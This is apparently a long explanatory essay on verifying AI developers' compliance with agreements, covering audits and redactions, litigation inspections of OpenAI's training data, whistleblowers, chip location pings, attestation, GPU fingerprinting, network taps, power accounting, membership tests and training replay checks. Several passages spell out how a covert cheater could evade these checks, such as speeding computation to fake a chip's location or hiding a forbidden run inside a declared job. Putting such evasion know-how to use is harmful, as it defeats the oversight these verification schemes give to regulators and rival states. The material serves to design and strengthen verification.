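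The public has to take much of this on trust from METR. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. That check was the part of the work closest to the compute accounting that Dean and Larsen propose.

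### Searching OpenAI's training data

Anthropic invited its evaluators, but in a lawsuit the inspectors work for the opposing party, and a judge can punish a company that refuses them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other newspapers later sued too. The newspapers needed to search the training data to prove their claims.

OpenAI set up two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware, and the newspapers' lawyers and experts used them to search the training datasets. In a parallel case in California, OpenAI and the book authors suing it agreed on stricter terms. The data was kept on a computer with no internet connection, in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Visitors signed a confidentiality agreement and left their phones and laptops outside. They could take notes on a computer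 that OpenAI supplied, but could not copy training data into their notes.

Two weeks into the newspapers' search, on 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results that the newspapers' team had stored on one of the machines, according to a letter the newspapers sent the court six days later. By then the team had spent more than 150 hours on the search. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the team couldn't use it to work out where the articles had gone into the models. The newspapers said they would have to redo about a week's work, but had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had asked for, and said the drive was only meant for temporary files.

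Whether or not this was an accident, the inspectors had kept their findings on a machine that the inspected company controlled. A covert cheater in OpenAI's position could have done the same thing on purpose and given the same explanation. An easy fix is for inspectors to send their notes and results, including the name and location of each file they find, to a machine held by a court officer or other neutral party at the end of every day. A hash commitment to the datasets before the first visit would also guard against changes between visits.

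Inspection cannot recover deleted data, but human inspectors can ask why it is missing. In 2022, before any of these lawsuits, OpenAI deleted two datasets of books that it had used to train earlier models. A program that searched only the surviving data would have reported no match. The authors' lawyers asked why the datasets were missing, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion.

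### Interviews and whistleblowers

A company's employees, like its messages and logs, can provide evidence of what it did. Three of the six layers of checks that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people, through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work by national agencies. Intelligence work doesn't need anyone's consent, but it produces evidence that other countries struggle to check.

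In interviews, inspectors look mainly for inconsistent accounts. If the cluster owner's head of operations says that 2,000 chips were idle in March for repairs, the inspectors can ask the technicians what was broken. How well this works currently depends on how well the people interviewed can lie. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might one day help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

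The formula for random checks shows how much inspectors can gain by following a lead when they choose whom to interview. Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a forbidden run, and that an interview with one of them has a 30% chance of exposing it. (The 30% is invented, and nobody has a good figure.) Ten interviews with randomly chosen employees have about a 6% chance of exposing the run. If the inspectors first work out from the organisation chart that only 40 people could have started a job of that size, and all 20 are among them, ten random interviews within that group have about an 80% chance.

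These figures assume that the interviews are independent, but a careful cheater will have its staff rehearse a shared story. Inspectors can make that harder by interviewing people separately on the same day and asking about small details that a rehearsal is likely to miss.

In a whistleblower programme, by contrast, the employee goes to the verifier. Baker and colleagues have in mind a narrow, private channel through which staff could report breaches of the agreement without giving the company's other secrets to the press. Its effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are to the company or the state.

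A cheater can reduce both the number of people who know about a forbidden run and the chance that they report it. A run on thousands of chips needs people to install the hardware, prepare the data and fix failures, but few of them need to know that it is banned. The cheater can tell the rest that it is an ordinary job for a customer. It can also choose loyal people and pay them well. A state can go further and threaten their families, which is why Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression.

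But this kind of secrecy also hampers the project. Engineers who don't know what a run is for are worse at fixing it, and a company that can trust only 20 people with a project can't put its best 200 on it. Routine interviews also help protect whistleblowers. If inspectors talk one-on-one with 50 employees every year, the employer can't easily tell which of them spoke up.

### When the company decides what auditors see

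Audits and inspections depend on access, which at present usually comes from the company being examined, on terms that vary a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Two weeks later METR published its assessment of research acceleration, for which it had seen far more material, but more of the text was redacted. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Regulators have had similar problems with audits under US privacy orders.

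Worse, a company with something to hide can refuse an audit altogether, or let the auditors in and steer them. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR conceded that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. Voluntary audits of this kind are good at catching mistakes and wishful thinking at companies that want to know about them, but much weaker against a company that cheats covertly.

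Auditors can limit the damage by disclosing each refusal. METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know roughly how much is missing. They can also compare that case with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

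A stronger remedy is to attach consequences to refusals. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define non-cooperation as a breach in itself, and that nuclear inspectors already treat it as a sign of a breach. A prover would then gain less by blocking an inspection. Standard terms of engagement, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would also stop companies from shopping for an auditor who asks for less.

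Companies may still be able to give secrets they can't publish to someone with legal authority. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the board, and in some cases to the regulator, and a shorter one to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the METR assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the complete version. The EU's AI Office already has powers of this kind, so it doesn't need a company to invite it.

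### Few auditors, short visits

METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, roughly half a year for one person, and covered one question. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Good evaluators are scarce partly because AI companies want to hire them. One member of the METR team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, which would help independence but shrink the pool of evaluators further in the short run.

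The pool of evaluators is growing, though. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six METR employees desks and equipment in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more organisations it is working with, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture can supply far more people than any nonprofit, but it also has a business partnership with Anthropic, and Anthropic's own conditions say that an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially. The partnership hardly makes a firm of Accenture's size dependent, but a reader would want to know about it.

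Even with enough auditors, a visit shows a company on one day. A run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s would take about twelve days at full speed. If inspectors come unannounced on four random days a year, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is

1 − (1 − 12/365)⁴

or about one in eight. With twelve visits a year it is about one in three. If the company knows the dates in advance, it can simply plan around them. The same arithmetic applies to officials who visit exported servers to see whether they are still in place.

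Auditors learn what happened between visits mostly by reading records. METR arrived in August 2026, but its data went back to March 2024. A single visit can cover a whole year if the company keeps complete logs and can't rewrite them. Preventing rewrites requires technical safeguards.

Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changing a model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review, and software would monitor the parts that change fastest. Basing evaluators permanently at a developer's offices is a step in that direction.

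### Leaks

An auditor that works with several rival companies holds secrets from all of them, which makes it a target for theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models in one and systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on similar grounds. Brinsa reports that he admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up.

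Companies already manage this risk when they open their books to financial auditors and potential buyers, and when they pay security testers to break into their networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the same arrangements, for example by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Working on the company's own equipment, as METR's staff at Anthropic do, keeps the data inside the company. It also recreates the problem the newspapers had at OpenAI, so the auditors need a protected place for their own notes.

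Such arrangements work because a court can punish the person who leaks. Rival states usually share no such court, and the inspector may report to an intelligence service. Treaty inspectors have long accepted limits on where they may go and what they may record, but those limits mostly protect objects. The secret in a training run is often an idea, such as a better way to prepare the data, and an engineer who understands it can remember it without taking notes.

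## The case for technical verification: chips and computing

A technical test could check whether a rival is keeping its promise without giving away the rival's ideas. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model above a certain size. Each wants proof that the other is keeping the agreement, but neither will open its weights, data or code to the other's engineers. A well-designed test would reveal only one fact, such as whether a set of chips had done a training run above the limit.

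Baker and colleagues argue that rival states may refuse to accept limits without such proof, because a state that keeps its promise falls behind if its rival secretly cheats. Shavit, whose 2023 proposal much of the later research builds on, argues that training a useful model and training one for crime take the same hardware and look the same from outside, so a government that can't tell them apart has to allow or ban both. For this reason, US export controls on AI chips block harmless uses along with dangerous ones. If foreign buyers could prove how they used the chips, American companies could sell more of them at less risk to national security.

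A device that records continuously also covers the days between visits, when a short training run could otherwise start and finish unseen.

The most ambitious plans require almost no trust between the two sides. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system for two hostile states with the best hackers in the world. The two sides should be able to install it in existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

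No single method does all of this. The main ones compare as follows:

| Method | What a good result shows | What the verifier still relies on | Chips already sold | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | The chip's signing key and honest servers | Yes, if they have a signing key | On the market |
| Hardware attestation | The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | The manufacturer and the key | Recent ones | On the market |
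| On-chip logging | Which weights the chip held at random moments | The manufacturer, the key and the logging firmware | Only if they can prove which firmware they run | Design proposal |
| GPU fingerprinting | The reply came from one particular chip | Nobody being able to imitate the chip | Yes, after someone records their fingerprints | Tests on 24 chips and on two |
| Network taps | Declared work explains the recorded traffic | No cable going around the tap | Yes | Pilot on one rack |
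| Power sensors and compute accounting | The chips had little time for undeclared work | The sensors and a good estimate of how fast each job should run | Yes | Research and demonstrations |

### Finding a chip by its response time

*Ping-based location verification* puts a limit on how far a chip can be from a server at a known place. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains the method, which has four steps:

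1. A trusted server, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go there and back. A chip that replies after t milliseconds is therefore at most

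100 × t kilometres

away. A reply after 5 ms puts it within 500 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, that circle takes in much of Malaysia and ends far short of mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 ms. Its owner could hold the reply back and make the chip seem even farther away, but could not make it seem nearer. With several landmarks, the verifier can narrow the location down to the area where the circles overlap.

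A GPS receiver would be much more precise. But GPS signals often don't reach chips inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

The rule that a chip can't seem nearer than it is fails if signals can travel faster than the verifier assumes. Radio signals travel at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would assume 300, and the 500 km circle would grow to 750 km. This makes it harder for honest owners to prove that their chips are close enough, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. After trying the cautious limit on real response times, IAPS expected honest chips to fail the test quite often, perhaps more than half the time.

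The verifier can instead have the landmarks ping one another to learn how fast traffic normally moves in the region. This shrinks the circles, but an owner with an unusually direct private line could then send traffic faster than the estimate and make a chip seem closer than it is. An unsigned guide with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites European research that located devices to within about 100 km. That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Gdansk in Poland from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away.

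Ping-based location is already in commercial use. Researchers have demonstrated it on H100s using ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, is software that the chip's owner installs to measure the delay to Nvidia's own servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide.

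Cost is unlikely to prevent wide adoption of location verification. In 2024, IAPS estimated the total at under $1 million over several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The more serious objection from chip companies has been that foreign customers will see tracking as surveillance and buy Chinese chips instead.

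*Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged ping-based location the most robust and feasible way to locate chips, provided that inspectors follow up suspicious results. It also found significant shortcomings in the method. A chipmaker has an interest in its own customers passing the check, and CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers that ping the chips.

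Even a perfect location check doesn't show what a chip is doing, because the chip replies just as fast during a forbidden training run as during a permitted one.

### Reports signed by the chip

Hardware attestation checks a chip's *firmware*, the built-in software that controls it. In Nvidia's version, offered through Fleet Intelligence, a small program on the server collects measurements of the firmware, and the chip signs them with its key. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the values for an untampered chip and returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand.

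Passing attestation shows that the chip is genuine and that its firmware is approved. It does not show what the chip has computed or, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, where the machine is. The verifier also has to trust Nvidia's system of keys.

Approved firmware could, however, keep a log of the chip's work. Shavit's plan depends on combining such a log with attestation, which shows that the chip was running the logging firmware and not a replacement installed by its owner. Each chip saves fingerprints of the weights in its memory at random moments. The developer separately keeps a transcript of every training run, consisting of the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. When inspectors find a fingerprint on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript that leads to those weights. If it can't, the inspectors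 have found an undeclared run.

Baker and colleagues think that features built into the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, because no other method is as close to the computation. But these features depend on the manufacturer, so rivals would have to trust each other's companies. China would need to trust an American company's keys and firmware, and its authorities have already raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips. Taking a chip apart may not reveal a hidden flaw either. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers built a flaw into a chip without adding or moving any component, which made the flaw almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

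Attestation through Fleet Intelligence works on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Shavit expected this sort of gap. Training runs small enough to use only older, unmonitored chips could go undetected, though this should matter less as those chips fall further behind newer ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) discusses a way to include older chips in verification. Engineers would add a secure processor next to the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could then save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years.

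They also identify the signing key as the main weakness of remote location checks. Someone who holds the chip may be able to extract its key and use another machine to sign in the chip's place.

### Recognising a chip without a key

One response is to identify the chip by its physical quirks. No two GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) are perfectly identical, because manufacturing always varies a little. In the test described in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), the many small processors on a GPU repeatedly race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip, so a record of that order serves as a fingerprint.

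Before a chip goes on sale, the manufacturer would run the race with many different *seeds*, random starting numbers that change how the race unfolds, and store the resulting fingerprints. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of these seeds, check that the chip's fingerprint matched the stored one, and time the reply. The landmark would use each seed only once, because otherwise the owner could save the first answer, move the chip and send the same answer again.

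Tee and Happel ran the race on 24 H200s, with two seeds and ten repetitions, for a total of 480 runs. They stored eight of the ten fingerprints for each chip and seed and tried to match the other two. A single fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two identified it every time. An even smaller study, *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026), measured how long different parts of a chip take to reach its memory. Two L40 chips had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across each chip differed enough to tell them apart every time.

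These results are promising but come from very few chips. A working system would have to tell millions apart, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after a chip travels, restarts or changes temperature. This is an important gap because every exported chip travels after the manufacturer records its fingerprint. Recording enough fingerprints to check a chip daily for five years would also take almost twelve hours per chip, since the manufacturer would need about 1,800 seeds, with eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run.

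The 2.9-second calculation time causes a bigger problem when the aim is to locate the chip. Tee and Happel warn that an owner might speed up the calculation and use the time saved to hide a longer signal journey. If the chip finished 1% sooner than the verifier expected, it would gain 29 ms, in which a signal can travel 2,900 km and back. A chip in Shenzhen could then pass as one in Singapore. At its present length, the test is much better at identifying the chip than at locating it.

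### Recording what goes in and out

Whoever the chips belong to and wherever they are, the data for a job has to reach them and the results have to leave. A *network tap* copies the traffic on a cable, which allows the verifier to check it against the prover's account of the work. In Cankaya's system this happens as follows:

1. The tap turns the traffic into hashes and sends only these to the verifier.
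2. The prover keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the prover loads the matching data into a few isolated computers inside its own data centre.
4. These computers confirm that the data fits the hashes, run the job again and check that it gives the recorded output. They also check whether the rules allow the job.
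5. If all is well, the verifier learns only that the chosen hashes passed.

A prover that has deleted or altered the data fails at the fourth step. The verifier can also return to old hashes years later with better software, so a cheater also has to pass tests that have not been invented yet.

Both the prover and the verifier must be able to trust the tap. The prover would worry about spying if the verifier built it, and the verifier would worry about forged hashes if the prover did. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

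Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes how a prover could check what the verifier's device sends out. A fibre splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, sends the same light to two places without any software. With splitters in the right places, the prover receives a copy of everything the device sends, so it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The isolated computers are also set up so that neither side has to trust the other's equipment. There are at least three sets, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and no verdict leaves the room unless all of them agree. The splitter design has so far run only in simulation, although most of its parts are already on the market.

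The amount of traffic a verifier must process depends on where the tap sits. Cankaya estimates that 400 gigabits per second would be enough for all traffic in and out of 100,000 GPUs that serve customers, an amount that a device costing a few thousand dollars can process. The chips in a training run exchange far more data with one another. To check training, the verifier must either tap the faster links between chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, or put the whole cluster behind one set of taps. Engineers are still testing whether splitters work at the speeds of the faster links.

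Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips instead of reading the data sent over them. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry text for customers, but not the constant exchange of data needed for a large training run across many such groups. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but wouldn't have to look at any code.

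Taps are much better at stopping a stolen or secretly trained model from leaving than at stopping a hidden job from running. Cankaya's device cleans outgoing traffic but can't reliably remove instructions hidden in incoming traffic, such as users' questions. Some information will also escape by other routes, such as faint radio signals. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep these leaks below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a 1,000-word document would take less than a minute. A cheater could therefore leave a forbidden model inside the data centre and smuggle out its answers.

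### Power meters and compute accounting

Meters and other analog sensors attach to existing equipment and reveal very little. For compute accounting, Baker and colleagues would use power readings to estimate how much computing a cluster did, then compare that total with the declared jobs. The verifier would also re-run samples of those jobs on secure computers, because a false declaration could still match the total.

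The power reading shows that the chips were busy, but not what they were computing. The owner of a cluster of 10,000 H100s could run a permitted job for eighteen days and a forbidden one for twelve, then declare a single permitted job that lasted thirty days. The meter would show thirty days of heavy use, matching the declared total, and a sample of the permitted job would give the right results when the verifier ran it again.

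The verifier can't notice the extra twelve days without knowing that the job should have taken only eighteen. Timing the samples helps, but the owner can blame the delay on faulty chips, restarts and slow software, which also slow legitimate training runs. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to estimate how fast a given job could have run on a given cluster and how much power it should have drawn. More accurate estimates would leave less room for a hidden job.

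Some researchers hope to recognise the type of job directly from the readings. In one demonstration that Cankaya describes, Hausenloy and Li gave the AI model Claude data on power, temperature, memory and chip activity, which it used to classify jobs as training or customer use and to estimate the size of the model being run. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be enough against a state trying to disguise a run, since it could make the job resemble something else. They think the method would be more likely to work if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could record the readings that each kind of job produces on that cluster.

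A check on memory could supplement the one on time. A hidden job needs memory for its weights, so the verifier can fill all the memory that should be free with random data and then ask for pieces of it at short notice. A server that had deleted the data to make room would take longer to respond because it would have to fetch the data from elsewhere. The delay is around a millionth of a second, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can measure it reliably enough to tell one server's memory from another's. Filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would also interrupt their work for tens of minutes.

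### Pilots and red teams

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Engineers have since begun to build some of them. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects from 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running jobs on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded *red team*, a group hired to attack the system, is trying to defeat it. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results even when the monitoring fails.

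The second project should be especially informative, because a demonstration with cooperative users shows that a device works but not that it would withstand a covert cheater trying to make it fail. Both projects are small, though, and a method that works on one rack may have problems on thousands of chips, with failing parts, mixed equipment and many customers at once.

According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo and Lucid would both benefit from such funding.

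### Guards, cables and seals

None of these methods works well in a building that only the prover's staff can enter, because they could bypass the tap with a second cable or the meter with a second power line. Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the site at all times, including its perimeter, the wiring of the taps and everyone who goes in. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen optical parts and sensors, in a laboratory if necessary. Seals and signing keys help, but Cankaya never relies on them alone.

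Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while checking chips' locations remotely in a hostile state still requires more secure chips. Nvidia also continues to visit customers' sites for checks after delivery.

Good monitoring equipment, though, reduces how much inspectors need to see. A guard who checks cables and seals doesn't learn trade secrets, such as how a developer prepares its data. This should make it easier for a company or a state to let the guard in. But this approach would still require foreign guards or cameras at every large data centre, which many governments would find hard to accept.

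The prover has a considerable advantage because it can build a copy of the monitoring system, practise attacks on it in private, and use only one that has worked every time. Cankaya proposes adding layers, so that a covert cheater, who has to succeed every time, must get past the taps, the re-run jobs and the guards at once.

That reasoning assumes that the verifier can recognise a failure. A hash may fail to match because somebody cheated, because of a software bug, or because a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce several false alarms daily. Ignoring them would give cheaters an excuse, but the agreement won't last long if the verifier treats each one as a violation. The two sides have to agree beforehand on who investigates a mismatch and what the investigators may look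 at, and the more serious cases will probably end with people examining the machines.

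## The case for technical verification: training data and model weights

A power meter or a network tap can show how much computing a developer did, but not whether the publisher's books were in the training data. The hash that the developer files under the publisher's contract can't show this either, unless a test links the hashed data to the weights.

A developer might want to prove any of four things:

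1. It used certain data.
2. It did not use certain data.
3. It used nothing except the data it declared.
4. The weights came from the declared training run.

A developer that advertises its use of licensed medical textbooks only has to prove that it trained on them. It is much harder to prove to a publisher that its books were not used, because leaving data out leaves no mark on the model's weights. The usual method is to prove that the declared data were all the data used in training, and then to search those data for the books. If the developer could have added an undeclared file, failing to find the books is only weak evidence that they were not used.

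| Method | What the verifier does | Certain data used | Certain data not used | Nothing else used | Weights came from this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership test | Queries the finished model | Sometimes | Weak evidence | No | No |
| Memorisation test | Looks for traces of the declared data in saved copies of the weights | Yes | No | No, without re-running suspicious parts | Good evidence |
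| Replay check | Re-runs randomly chosen training steps | Yes | Yes, for exact passages | Yes, with some chance of error | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Checks a mathematical proof of the training | Yes | Yes, for exact passages | Yes | Yes |

### Questioning the finished model

The method that takes the fewest resources is a *membership test*, which needs no records from the developer. The tester queries a trained model to predict whether a text was in its training data, usually by measuring the model's *loss* on the text. The better the model predicts the text, the lower the loss. Training on a text lowers the loss, so a very low loss suggests that the developer used it.

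But loss can also be low because the prose is plain or the passage is widely quoted online. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should judge these tests by how many training texts they find while wrongly flagging at most about one in 1,000 texts that weren't in the training data. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 200 of the publisher's 4,000 books even if the developer had used none of them.

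The biggest problem for membership inference tests is texts that resemble the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag both a training text and its close neighbours. They imagine an auditor who presents such a test in court. The accused company discredits the auditor by running the same test on similar texts it never trained on and showing the judge how many are flagged.

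*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) takes the objection further, arguing that an outsider can't even estimate the rate of false accusations for a large commercial model. The outsider would need to know how the model would have scored the book if the developer had left it out of the training data, and they know neither what is in that data nor how the developer selected it.

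There are three exceptions. A publisher can plant a random sentence (a *canary*) in a book before the developer collects it, the text can carry a watermark, or the tester can get the model to reproduce the text itself. Canaries provide the evidence that is easiest to quantify. Suppose a publisher writes 1,000 equally plausible sentences, picks one at random and prints it in a new book. If the developer never used the book, the printed sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss of the 1,000. This method works only for future books, so it can't help with the 4,000 already in print.

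A negative result is even weaker evidence. For example, a test might find 10% of the books a developer used and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others (both figures are invented). If the publisher initially thought there was a 50% chance that the developer had used a given book, a positive result would raise that probability to 99%, but a negative one would lower it only to 47%. Testing the whole catalogue helps, because the test would flag around 400 books if the developer had used all of them and about four if it had used none. But the publisher would still be relying on an error rate that it can't measure.

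### Traces left during training

A verifier who can examine the training process has much more evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined the problem of *proof-of-training-data*, in which a developer must convince a verifier that a given set of weights came from particular data. As in Shavit's plan, the developer hands over a transcript of the training run, including its *checkpoints* (the saved copies of the weights). Repeating the whole run from the transcript would settle most questions, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

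They found ways to test whether a transcript is genuine that take less computation. A cheater could try to fake one by starting from weights that another run had nearly finished, or by ordering false data so that it steers training towards the existing weights. To prevent this, the developer has to hash every item in the dataset, combine the hashes with a short random number and hash the result. The final hash is the *seed* that fixes both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order, so the cheater can't adjust the data afterwards to fit the weights.

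The verifier then looks for a trace that training data leave in the weights. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it for each text and checkpoint as

memorisation = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text

In an accurate transcript, this figure is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text. If the developer invented the checkpoints or skipped the data, the peak is missing or in the wrong place. Checking 1% of the data this way would take the verifier about 1.3% as much computing as the original training run.

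In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (individual weights), the tests detected transcripts that joined two different training runs, checkpoints made by averaging other checkpoints, and segments in which the developer had skipped 5% of the data.

They were much worse at finding additions. The verifier can't measure memorisation of a text it doesn't know about. Re-running a segment reveals extra data, but only if the verifier chooses the right segment. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was 5% more data in one of 18 segments, or about 0.3% of the whole run. The publisher's books might come to 500 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words), which is 0.005% of a run on 10 trillion tokens. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the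 model generates its own data during training and nobody can fix that data in advance. And the verifier has to see the data and the weights, which a rival state would not allow.

### Recording and replaying the steps

To catch small additions, a verifier needs a record of every training step. The verifier can re-run all the steps if both sides can get the same numbers. Chips round after each sum, so adding numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses this problem for an outside auditor who repeats the training. In one comparison, the training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5, so the auditor would need roughly as much computing as the developer.

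Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the work by recording every step and repeating only a few. They designed the system so that researchers could show that their published results were honest, and tested it on language models. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the software records a hash of the starting weights and of the program that carries out one training step. It also limits the size of that program, because a large enough program could have the forbidden data hidden inside it.
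2. At every step, it takes a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. It multiplies each block of weights by a fixed set of random numbers, which gives a much smaller block, and hashes the result. It also hashes the data used in that step.
3. It puts these hashes in a signed record that includes a hash of the previous record. The records form a *hash chain*, in which nobody can change, remove or insert a record without breaking every later link.
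4. Once the fingerprints are on the chain, a random number derived from them decides whether to check the step. The trainer can't tell beforehand which steps to keep honest.
5. For a chosen step, the software restores the earlier weights, runs the step again and compares the results. This is a *replay check*.
6. At the end, the verifier confirms that the chain is unbroken, that the replays matched, and that the finished model has the last fingerprint.

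If the trainer falsifies one step and the software replays each step with probability p, the false step escapes replay with probability 1 − p. For two false steps to escape, both have to be lucky, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance that k false steps all escape is therefore

(1 − p)ᵏ

Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of training steps. At that rate, the chance of missing every false step is 37% if there are 100, 5% if there are 300, and 0.004% if there are 1,000. These figures use the same formula for random checks as before and assume that replaying a false step always reveals it.

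A developer cheating covertly would respond by packing the forbidden data into as few steps as possible. Suppose each step processes 10 million tokens. If the developer spreads the publisher's 500 million tokens across batches, at 1% of each, it has to falsify 5,000 steps and will almost certainly be caught. If it fills whole batches with them, it has to falsify only 50 and has about a 60% chance of escaping. A penalty of a little over two and a half times the gain would still deter it. Replaying 10% of steps would cut the chance of escape to 0.5%, but would take more computing.

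The formula assumes that every replay of a false step exposes it. Liu and Sharma could prove only a much weaker guarantee for the worst case, because a cheater might find a change to the weights that the fingerprint does not register. The replay also compares one randomly chosen weight in full, but in a model with two billion weights this check could easily miss the change. But when Liu and Sharma optimised a model of 100 million parameters to evade the fingerprint, they still detected every altered version.

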